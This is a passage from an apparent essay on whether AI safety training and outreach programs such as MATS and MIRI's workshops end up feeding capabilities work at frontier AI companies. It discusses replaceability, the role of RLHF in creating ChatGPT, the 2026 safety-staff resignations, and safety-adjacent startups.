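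Engineers who mainly run experiments should therefore become easier to replace, while people with good research judgment should become scarcer. Kidd made a similar point in the discussion of his essay, writing that MATS mostly trains "Iterators", researchers who are good at carrying out experiments, and that AI is increasingly replacing or supplementing them. The average alumnus who joins a capabilities team may then do less harm than before, but the rare alumnus with excellent judgment could do more, because she can direct many AI agents at once and very few people could replace her.

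However, AI could also increase the demand for ordinary engineers. 80,000 Hours expected in 2014 that demand for knowledge workers would be inelastic because firms had no easy substitute for them, but coding agents are now such a substitute. At list prices, the AI that the median OpenAI researcher uses would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days, more than the top rate for an Anthropic resident. If a company can shift money between agents and engineers as their prices change, *d* is larger and a newcomer displaces fewer people. The newcomer may displace some agents instead, so the number of staff would rise by more than the amount of research.

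### Whether fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway

Replaceability is about what the company would have done without the alumna, not what she would have done without the program. MATS addressed the second question in 2023, when it claimed that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. It cited their technical degrees and noted that mentors generally chose people already involved in machine learning.

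The claim is convincing for a doctoral student in machine learning, but much less so for a fellow from mathematics or physics, who might go into finance, as Neel Nanda nearly did, or stay at a university.

Machine learning is also far broader than frontier capabilities work. Suppose that 10 alumni join teams that build frontier models. Without the program, 2 would have done so anyway, 5 would have worked on something like image generation, and 3 would have left AI altogether. MATS's claim is true of 7 of the 10. But if an engineer working on image generation does a tenth as much harm as one on a frontier team, the program has still added as much harm as 7.5 frontier engineers, before adjusting for replaceability.

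MATS also offered the reassurance that it advertised mainly through AI safety forums, job boards and word of mouth, and that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. This fits poorly with the previous claim, because although both can be true of MATS as a whole, they often describe different fellows. Someone from those communities might have found another route into safety work, perhaps in policy or theory, without ever learning to train large models. If she learns this at MATS and later joins a capabilities team, the program has added her to capabilities work.

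The claim may have become more accurate since 2023, because frontier companies have grown and would now attract more of these people without MATS's help. MATS could test the claim by checking how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected now build frontier models. If a smaller share of accepted applicants do, MATS is drawing people away from capabilities work.

### Whether charities subsidise company recruitment

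Charities pay for most of the training, and some of the richest companies in the world hire the graduates. The critic who discussed Kidd's essay accused those who want to scale up the field of "shoveling talent into" frontier companies. The critic was talking about safety researchers, but the accusation is harder to answer when alumni join capabilities teams. Kidd replied that he did not think the companies' rapid growth was good for the world, but that it would also be bad if the supply of safety researchers did not keep up.

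The financial subsidy to capabilities teams is tiny. A 12-week MATS stipend is $15,000. If between 2 and 10 percent of a cohort of 120 end up in capabilities work, charities have spent $36,000 to $180,000 on stipends for them. The median OpenAI researcher uses $36,000 worth of AI, the low end of that range, in 15 working days. Including housing, computing and staff would raise the cost of training, perhaps to several times as much, but a frontier company could still easily afford it.

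The subsidy therefore matters only if it supplies people the companies could not get by spending more. Anthropic already pays for its own fellowship and residency. If Anthropic would have trained the same engineer itself, the charity has saved it a small sum and caused almost no additional capabilities work. But if she came to AI through a safety reading group and a funded bootcamp, and Anthropic would never have found her otherwise, the company has gained an engineer without paying for her training.

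The elasticities also determine who keeps the financial benefit. According to Kuhn's analysis, workers keep a share *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the gains when labor supply increases, and firms keep the rest. With *d* at 0.5 and *s* at 1, firms capture two thirds of the training's value, mainly through lower pay, but employment rises by only a third of a job. With *d* at 3, firms capture only a quarter, but employment rises by three quarters of a job. So companies profit most from charity-funded training when it adds the fewest engineers. A critic worried about faster AI progress should care about the added engineers, even if the firms' financial gain looks more unfair.

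MATS tried to discourage people who mainly wanted an industry career. In 2023 its grants were well below what its median fellow could have earned as an industry intern, and applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety. The questions probably deter some of these people. The lower pay is a weaker deterrent, because three months of it is a good investment for anyone who expects the program to lead to a job at a frontier company.

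## Safety jobs inside frontier AI companies

Many of the fellows who go on to a frontier company join its safety team, and people disagree about whether to count them as safety or capabilities workers. Kidd estimates that 22 percent of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Counting such staff as capabilities workers lowered the worked example's threshold for net harm from 4.8 to 1.5. No other choice about classifying alumni changes the result as much.

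### Why safety researchers join the companies

Frontier companies have models that outsiders usually cannot study. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit, but even he concedes that the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Outsiders sometimes get access, but on the company's terms. When METR got access, for example, Anthropic redacted its report.

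Staff may also influence what the company does. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a new model can ask for more safeguards or a later release, and managers may listen to a colleague more readily than to an outside critic. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releasing new models (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Paul Christiano joined that committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". Few alumni will sit on such a committee, but it presumably relies on what the company's safety staff find.

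A third argument is that every company building advanced AI needs a strong alignment team, whether or not the company should be building it. Outside researchers can invent a way to detect deception, but someone inside has to apply it to the company's own models. If conscientious people stay away, others will do this work with less care, or nobody will do it. Joe Benton often heard this reasoning at Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes colleagues who felt trapped because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but would be replaced by less conscientious people if they stopped.

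Fortune (2024) reported that researchers worried about future AI had developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. The same methods keep a chatbot from using racist language, which also makes it easier to sell.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, makes the fullest case against these jobs. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers advanced frontier AI so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

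A language model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer a question. RLHF makes it more useful in three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*.
3. Developers adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher scores.

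In the usual version, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50 percent if the two scores are equal and 73 percent if A scores one point higher. Once trained on a modest number of human judgments, the reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

RLHF appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behavior even when they can't write down a rule for it. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike also saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight, which means ways for people to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Ngo thinks the later steps rarely followed.

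OpenAI's early experiments used simple simulated environments. The team then applied RLHF to language models, and Irving recalls that it struggled to get them to obey instructions until it decided to make the models stronger. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the push from GPT-1 to the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. He justified this partly by arguing that alignment research needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

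OpenAI combined RLHF with GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which followed users' instructions much better than GPT-3 did. By 2021 another OpenAI team under John Schulman was building WebGPT, which could search the internet before answering. Schulman presented this partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. That persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join.

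ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, drew on both projects. Ngo understands that it inherited techniques from InstructGPT and much of WebGPT's code. A researcher on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but left out the unreliable browser. It then attracted many billions of dollars to AI, and Ngo considers its launch one of the events that most accelerated the field.

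Safety researchers played a similar part at DeepMind and Anthropic. After moving to DeepMind, Irving started work with Jack Rae on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. It had to build a capable assistant before it could try to make one helpful, honest and harmless.

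Parts of this history rest on Ngo's memory and on private conversations, and his judgments about people's motives are hard to check. But his argument does not require anyone to have been insincere, since people with honest aims could have produced the same chatbot. He also says he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power.

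Few of these people can have come from today's fellowships. MATS began in late 2021, when OpenAI had already done most of the work on InstructGPT and WebGPT. The history still matters for the programs because it shows that a few people on a safety team can speed up AI far more than a typical capabilities hire does. An evaluator who went by job titles would have counted every one of those people as a benefit.

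### Christiano's defense of the work

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate examples of good conversations. That simpler method, supervised learning, needs no reward model. He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have led to a sharper jump in AI abilities later.

Against the first claim, Ngo cites OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, in which judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ngo adds, from a chart in the paper, that the larger model had already had supervised training. Had it not, the result would show only that some training helps. If he has read the chart correctly, RLHF improved the answers more, in the judges' view, than a hundredfold increase in size did.

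Ngo includes a caveat from Beth Barnes, who thinks the result is probably exaggerated because the model was trained to please the people who judged it. The public might have noticed much less difference. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

He also mentions Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and often behaved erratically. Sydney is only one case, and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Testimony from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, seems more useful. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail on Sparrow because it seemed too easy, but concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

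Christiano could be right that a slightly worse product would have caused the same excitement, but nobody released a polished chatbot without RLHF at the same time as ChatGPT, so there is no direct comparison. The evidence favors Ngo on the narrower question of whether RLHF made the product better.

Christiano's second argument is about overhang, AI researchers' term for an ability that exists in some form but that nobody has yet put to use. He argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Investment would have stayed low until somebody made the models useful, then risen abruptly. Christiano prefers an early start and gradual change because they give society more warning and leave fewer easy improvements for later developers to find.

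An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose the underlying ability of language models grows by 1 unit a year, and by 2 units a year once a popular chatbot attracts investment. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at 12 units.

| Chatbot appears | Sudden jump in visible ability | AI becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 units | Year 7 |
| Year 5 | 5 units | Year 8.5 |

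Waiting causes a bigger shock but gives safety researchers another year and a half. Progress after the late launch would have to run at 3.5 units a year instead of 2 to cancel that gain completely. Christiano expects some catching up, since investors would rush in and find many easy improvements, but the amount is disputed.

Ngo's simplest answer is that research takes time, so starting earlier usually means getting further. He adds that the safety community found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other limit would slow progress later. The most plausible remaining limit was the supply of computer chips. But AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so the early start seems to have attracted enormous new investment in chips as well as using up existing ones.

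Some safety researchers now expect AI to improve its own software so quickly that chips hardly slow it down. If they are right, work meant to prevent a hardware overhang brought that danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks anyone who does can no longer defend the early acceleration as a way to prevent an overhang. This doesn't prove that delaying a chatbot would have been better, because nobody can observe what would have happened, but it does put the burden of proof on those who say that speeding up AI buys time.

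Another defense is replaceability, the argument that a rival might have released a chatbot if OpenAI had not. Ngo expects that ChatGPT's developers reasoned this way, but points out that the most likely rivals also employed alignment researchers who told themselves the same thing.

Suppose three companies could each launch such a product. If only one holds back, another launches three months later. If all three hold back, no one launches for three years. Each team can correctly estimate that its own restraint would gain only three months, but the three estimates add up to nine months, a quarter of the delay they could achieve together. A training program that sends people to all three companies affects them all at once, so it should not judge its effect by the three-month figure alone.

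### Whether safety research speeds up releases

Safety research that never leads to anything as important as RLHF may still do harm if its methods work only on today's models. In September 2026, a commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a post about protest resignations, argued that such research solves the visible problems and leaves the hidden ones. This lets companies release stronger models sooner, the commenter said, and leaves less time for the slow research that Soares worried about.

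Whether this is right depends on how a company decides when to release. Suppose a new model has 12 known serious flaws and 3 hidden ones. The company will release the model once only 2 known flaws remain, and its safety team fixes one a month, so the release is 10 months away. If new staff double that rate, the company releases after 5 months, but the model is no safer at release because it still has 2 known and 3 hidden flaws.

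Now suppose competition forces the company to release after 5 months, however many flaws remain. The original team would have fixed 5 flaws and left 7 known ones in the model, while the larger team leaves only 2. The new staff have then made the model much safer without speeding anything up.

David Robinson's account of OpenAI sounds closer to the second case. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, where he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Pareesa Afreen reports his view that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. The more a company rushes, the weaker the claim that its safety staff are speeding it up, though they may still make the rush look more responsible than it is.

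The example also suggests that finding flaws has a different effect from fixing them. At a company that releases a model only after fixing its known flaws, someone who discovers one of the 3 hidden flaws delays the release and makes the model safer. An evaluator of training programs might therefore distinguish alumni who test models from those who improve them, though many safety researchers do both.

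### What employees can say in public

Company staff know more about the risks than almost anyone, and the public benefits if they say what they know. Ngo argues that employment discourages this. He could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Christiano's good predictions and careful thinking then made OpenAI's whole strategy look sounder. Ngo says he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better, and admits that he once voted down a critical post because he feared it would alienate the company.

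Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He gave up a lot of money by refusing to sign an agreement that would have restricted what he could say.

A more recent case is harder to judge. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. News reports identified them as safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers cannot disclose technical secrets freely, but argued that the type of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had not explained enough (爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). A company has to protect its secrets, but remaining staff who don't know what the three did may become more cautious than the rules require.

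Some people do speak out while still employed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, and was not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other important staff at Anthropic endorsed similar warnings. They did so after a colleague resigned, which may have made it easier for them to speak.

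Having worked at a company can also make a critic more credible. In the discussion of Ngo's history, a commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo has an audience partly because he joined OpenAI first, and that someone with more foresight who refused to join would have been ignored. The commenter's own group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and chose not to write about them. The group got almost no credit for this and struggled to raise money and keep staff.

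Ngo proposes that staff publicly state which beliefs their decision to work at a company depends on, and say so when those beliefs change or prove false. For example, if Amodei had publicly committed Anthropic to not advancing capabilities, employees and outsiders could have objected when it began advancing them. Before the September resignations, Ngo noted that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over that change.

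### The resignations of 2026

Several safety staff had already left the companies that year. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February with a letter that described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and help show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

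Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September drew far more attention. Coxon, a research engineer who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in the race to build AI that can improve itself, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He told *Time* that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and felt the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

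A month later, Robinson criticized OpenAI for finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted OpenAI to use layers of safeguards, as airlines and nuclear plants do. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, according to 爱范儿. If someone in that position felt unable to change how OpenAI worked, a new fellow is unlikely to manage it.

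On 8 October, Bengio published his open letter to AI researchers. He acknowledged there were real reasons to stay at these companies and said he was not judging those who did. But he thought company safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. He asked readers who truly put safety first to leave.

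Bengio was also recruiting them for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, which builds AI meant to be safe by design. He said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest in hiring them doesn't make his advice wrong.

His advice seems better suited to senior staff than to new alumni. Safety organisations outside the companies have many junior applicants but are short of people who can supervise them, which a researcher with years of experience at Anthropic could do. A recent fellow who turns down a company job may just join the juniors competing for a few places at nonprofits, in which case the company loses some safety work and the rest of the field gains little.

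People who favored staying had made their case a month earlier, after Coxon's resignation. The post about protest resignations urged employees to refuse harmful tasks and let the company decide whether to fire them. It predicted that such a dismissal would embarrass the company more than a resignation would, and that refusing would give colleagues courage. An employee who stays also keeps someone with fewer scruples from taking the job.

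One commenter joined OpenAI and committed from the first day not to work on capabilities or anything else harmful. This worked, but the commenter had an easygoing manager and an established reputation in machine learning, which gave more protection than a new graduate of a training program would have. The commenter also said that OpenAI's culture was different then.

Others doubted that companies would fire anyone over such a refusal, since they could give the employee a harmless job with no influence and wait for a better excuse. A refusal is also hard for outsiders to verify, unlike a resignation, and easy for the employee to weaken. Coxon's resignation led to a story in *The Wall Street Journal*, although a commenter noted that such coverage requires preparing with a journalist beforehand.

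Neither the staff who stay nor those who resign publicly are neutral witnesses. Staff who stay have salaries and friendships that depend on believing their work is useful. Most of those who resign publicly have decided that it was not, and we hear little from people who leave quietly for other reasons. Some readers of Robinson's essay suggested that departing employees should disclose how much company stock they had sold, since being rich makes it easier to follow one's conscience.

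### Three tests for a company safety job

The arguments on both sides apply to some safety jobs much better than to others. One useful test of a job is whether the company would have paid for the same work even without any concern about catastrophe. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and does not insult them, so a company will pay for that anyway. A safety-minded employee who provides it adds little safety and may improve the product.

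Research on controlling much more capable AI is less likely to attract company money. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team for this work. *The New Yorker* found that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, Tech Brew reports. A researcher adds more by getting such work done despite the company's priorities than by doing work that managers would have funded anyway. But it is hard to tell in advance which work a company would have funded anyway. Ngo thinks the early RLHF work looked much like what a farsighted person interested only in capabilities would have done, and hardly anyone recognised its commercial value at the time.

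The value of a safety job also depends on whether the company publishes the work. A published method for detecting deception helps every developer, not just the one that invented it. Publishing also lets outsiders check the results, which an internal safety report does not. However, OpenAI's published RLHF research helped spread a technique for building better products. Ngo praises people who kept quiet about ideas they thought would speed up AI, including a researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason step by step) more than a year before it became common. So publishing makes a safety job more beneficial when the results reveal risks or help reduce them, but it can make the job more harmful when the main result is a better way to train models.

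The hardest test of this work is whether it ever restrains a release. By late September 2026, OpenAI had scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Transformer, the publication that carried Bengio's letter, called this a good decision but argued that it should not have been OpenAI's to make. The decision is strong evidence for the value of safety jobs if the safety team's findings led to it, but no evidence if the model was simply disappointing.

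Promises of restraint are weaker evidence, because companies can withdraw them. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Christiano asks the public to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

A program could ask alumni at frontier companies for one example from the past year in which their work delayed, changed or stopped a release. Confidentiality would keep some from answering, and a researcher on long-term problems might have no example yet. Even rough answers would be better than counting all of these people the same way. In the worked example, suppose the tests classify the work of 11 of the 22 company safety staff as harmful. The program then adds 69 × 0.3 = 20.7 safety workers and 5 + 11 × 0.3 = 8.3 capabilities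 workers, and it does net harm only if one capabilities hire does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as one safety hire does good.

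## Outreach that inspires AI developers and company founders

A safety program can send people into capabilities work without teaching them any technical skills, by persuading them that AI matters. One account of this comes from someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, with recruiting between 2018 and 2020. This person worked at MIRI's AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, which were held over four days at a house in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* lists reasoning techniques, forecasting and the main technical problems among the topics. There were about nine workshops a year, and the later ones had about 15 participants each.

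In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, the helper described the participant they had most obviously influenced. This person seemed quite uninterested in AI safety when they first talked, but by the end said they had decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it when the helper told the story.

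The conversations changed the participant's career, but in the wrong direction. The helper called this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect, such as a sedative that makes a patient agitated. The helper's favorite example is the chemist Fritz Haber, whose discoveries helped to mass-produce fertilizer, explosives and chemical weapons, and may have saved millions of lives and led to millions of deaths.

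This is one case from workshops that had perhaps 135 participants a year. The helper guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, and thinks they failed more by achieving too little than by doing damage. Kidd pointed out that people in AI safety did not shun OpenAI at the time, so the participant may well have believed the job would help. Kidd also conceded that some companies MATS alumni join today could later look just as bad.

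### How a warning can recruit AI developers

Anyone who warns about advanced AI has to argue that it will be extremely powerful and could cause a catastrophe, and usually that it will come soon. Listeners who accept only that it will be powerful may see a great business opportunity, while those who accept the whole argument may decide that careful people like themselves should build it first.

The technical side of AI safety can also attract people for its own sake. In a post written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo imagined the smartest young machine-learning researchers continuing to come to AI safety gatherings because they were the best places to discuss the latest models. That would be excellent for recruitment, but people who come mainly for the models may prefer jobs building them.

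The effects of a brief contact are especially hard to predict. The AIRCS helper called such conversations low-information, high-leverage bets. A recruiter who spends three hours with someone may influence 30 years of work, which is why the multiplier argument is attractive. But three hours is too short to learn much about the person's motives, and the recruiter has almost no control over what happens next.

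The helper also suspected that the people who are easiest to influence quickly may be more confused about strategy than others. If so, a company recruiter could change their minds just as quickly. There may also be more easy ways to increase AI risk than to reduce it. For example, a newly enthusiastic engineer can apply to companies hiring thousands of people, or to a few safety organisations short of supervisors.

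The break-even ratio shows how often outreach can backfire before it does net harm. Suppose it persuades a group of people to change careers, and a share *c* of them go into capabilities work while the rest go into safety. If *R* is the break-even ratio, the outreach does net good when

> c < R / (1 + R)

With MATS's ratio of between 5 and 10, outreach would do net good as long as fewer than 83 to 91 percent of these people went into capabilities. With a ratio of 1, the limit is 50 percent. A few stories like the one from AIRCS are therefore weak evidence of net harm, unless one of the people involved has far more influence than the rest. *Counterproductive Altruism* argues more generally that some charitable projects do orders of magnitude more harm than moderately harmful ones.

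Some people in the field are much less confident that their work does more good than harm. One of them, quoted in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, put the odds that such work does good at slightly better than even, but worse than 51 to 49. If good and bad outcomes were equally large, a project with 51 to 49 odds would have 2 percent of the expected value of one that was certain to help. The speaker still considers AI safety a high-impact cause, presumably because 2 percent of a very large benefit is still large.

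*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* rejects Ngo's idea that activists are especially prone to achieving the opposite of their aims. It argues that ordinary failures explain most of his examples, and that studying their causes directly is better. The AIRCS case may also have an ordinary cause, such as a lack of contact with the participant after the workshop, which organisers could fix without a theory of why movements backfire.

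### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest claimed backfire is the founding of the frontier AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a comparison by METR researcher Daniel Filan, who said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

Safety advocates considered building advanced AI themselves before any of these companies existed. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its original mission was to create friendly AI, and it later turned to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

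Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* that Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had been an early member of LessWrong and had given talks warning about the dangers of general AI. This shows that he knew the safety arguments and took them seriously, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's existence depended on them. Demis Hassabis, who held almost all the executive power by 2018, had his own strong scientific views about how to build intelligent machines.

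Legg's later work at DeepMind shows how one belief can lead to both safety and capabilities research. When Ngo joined the company in 2018, Legg had recently founded a technical safety team and a secretive team that worked on building general AI. Some employees called the second one the "danger team". Ngo remembers that both teams took general AI unusually seriously for DeepMind. Both had trouble recruiting.

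The link between safety writing and OpenAI seems more direct. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea of existential risk from AI to a wide audience in 2014. Transformer reports that the book partly motivated OpenAI's founding the following year, and that warnings of this kind inspired Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive. Marius Hobbhahn received the same book as a new student, so it may have helped to create both OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests frontier companies' models.

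A book can shape a company's mission even if its founders would have started an AI company anyway, and founders may cite safety for reasons other than concern about it. Altman used to argue that faster progress towards general AI would be safer because it would prevent a jump in capabilities later, when more computing power became available. Ngo accepted this at the time, but changed his mind about Altman's motives after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make computing power grow faster. If Ngo is right about Altman, warnings about AI may have done more to help OpenAI recruit safety-minded staff than to inspire its founding.

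Safety funders also supported OpenAI. In a discussion of Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, one commenter cited the view that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the world's situation significantly worse by funding the company. The commenter did not think MIRI's technical work had done so.

Anthropic has the closest ties to the safety field. Before co-founding it, Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team and was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and influential research agenda. It is hard to imagine Anthropic in its present form without that field, though Amodei might have started some other AI company. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. But he argues that Amodei's racing on OpenAI's behalf helped create the problem that Anthropic is now supposed to solve by racing.

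News of rapid progress also persuaded people who never attended a safety event. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that general AI was plausible.

Geoffrey Irving took a similar message from OpenAI to DeepMind. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which describes DeepMind as being in a race without realizing it. Irving knew OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not reveal this, but urged his new colleagues to catch up and argued that language alone could teach a model much of what people know about the world.

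### Whether these foundings count against field-building

In March 2026 a commenter on Multiplier's essay wrote that all three companies were, loosely speaking, results of field-building. The commenter argued that field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if the companies count, but was not sure that they should.

One reply was that the benefits must then be counted as broadly as the harms. The same efforts produced people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them for help understanding AI. The person replying thought this might outweigh the harm from faster AI progress, but still found it plausible that the overall effect was negative.

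Another reply was that a slower world would not have used its extra time well. In a hypothetical case, dangerous AI arrives in year 20 with the safety field, and serious preparation begins in year 8. Without the field, dangerous AI arrives in year 25, but preparation begins only in year 20, when AI products start to alarm the public. The field would then have brought the danger forward by five years but given society 12 years to prepare instead of five.

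The conclusion reverses if other people would have started preparing in year 10, because the slower world would then have had 15 years of preparation. They might have, since Timelines Wiki lists commentary by I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy between 1950 and 2000, before its period of AI safety organisations begins. Occasional warnings would surely have continued without the field, but a few essays are much less preparation than the work of a thousand paid researchers.

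Other people might also have founded similar companies. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, someone argued that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. Companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, for example, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. If so, the field deserves little blame for the companies or credit for the response to them. An evaluator who assumes that others would have given the same warnings about OpenAI can't fairly assume that nobody else would have founded a company like it.

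The AIRCS helper's story prompted a similar exchange. One person could hardly imagine humanity surviving unless somebody made the danger known, and expected that many early attempts to help would fail because the problem is so confusing. Another agreed that staying silent would have been wrong, but thought the field could have publicised the risk in ways that backfired less often.

The founding of the three companies is weaker evidence against today's programs. MATS started in late 2021, after all three existed. Someone who replied to the March comment also pointed out that AI now attracts vast resources from people with no interest in catastrophic risk, so new field-building should speed up AI much less than before. That seems right for publicity, since investors no longer need a safety advocate to tell them AI could be important. An individual engineer may still need persuading, as the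 AIRCS participant did.

The commenter who wanted benefits counted broadly still expected some kinds of field-building to do serious harm. Their rough test is whether a program sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, rather than to places where the main incentive is to help people understand the situation accurately.

### Newer companies with roots in AI safety

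Some newer startups also grew out of AI safety. Mechanize, whose founders came from the AI research group Epoch, sells training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scores, such as fixing bugs in software. A model attempts each task many times, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Better environments can therefore make models more capable at real work.

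*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize's founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), begins with the safety community's charge that their work will destroy the world. The founders complain that their critics have no standard argument and no single text to respond to.

A defender of such businesses, in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, thought that training environments designed for safety do more good than harm. If they train models to lie less, any remaining lies are more informative, and developers can set monitoring systems to react to smaller signs of trouble. Models that behave well could also help with safety research. The defender saw a chance of over 50 percent that such ordinary methods, done well, would be enough to produce models that could help in this way. The main drawback, in this view, is that AI companies would look more competent than they are,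 and the world might miss some early warnings.

A critic replied that most environments would become general training data. For example, a founder might sell a Wikipedia navigation task as a way to reduce false statements when it mainly makes the model more useful. This is a serious problem for a startup that sells to frontier companies. It earns money by supplying what they want to buy, and they would probably get much of it elsewhere if the startup did not exist.

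Ngo sees the same pattern among investors. He reports that Situational Awareness, a fund he associates with AI safety, invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. That is far more than Coefficient Giving's team spent on field-building in 2025.

Kidd compares two such startups with about 150 organisations that promote safety, a ratio of 75 to 1. To cancel the benefit, each startup would have to do as much harm as 75 average organisations do good. But 75 to 1 is the ratio of good organisations to bad ones only if all 150 do some good. When Kidd named seven that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, the critic was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or confused about the other four. By the critic's judgment, the ratio of good to bad in that group was only 2 to 1.

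Kidd thinks it is hard for a startup to do much harm when the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. His exceptions are a new frontier company about the size of the French developer Mistral and a toxic advocacy group, and he wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras were exceptions too. One reader argued that founders in AI safety should avoid risk because such large harm is possible. An investor in 100 ordinary startups can lose only the money invested, so one great success can pay for all the failures, but a founder who speeds up dangerous AI can do harm that no other founder's success makes up for.

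### Mass outreach

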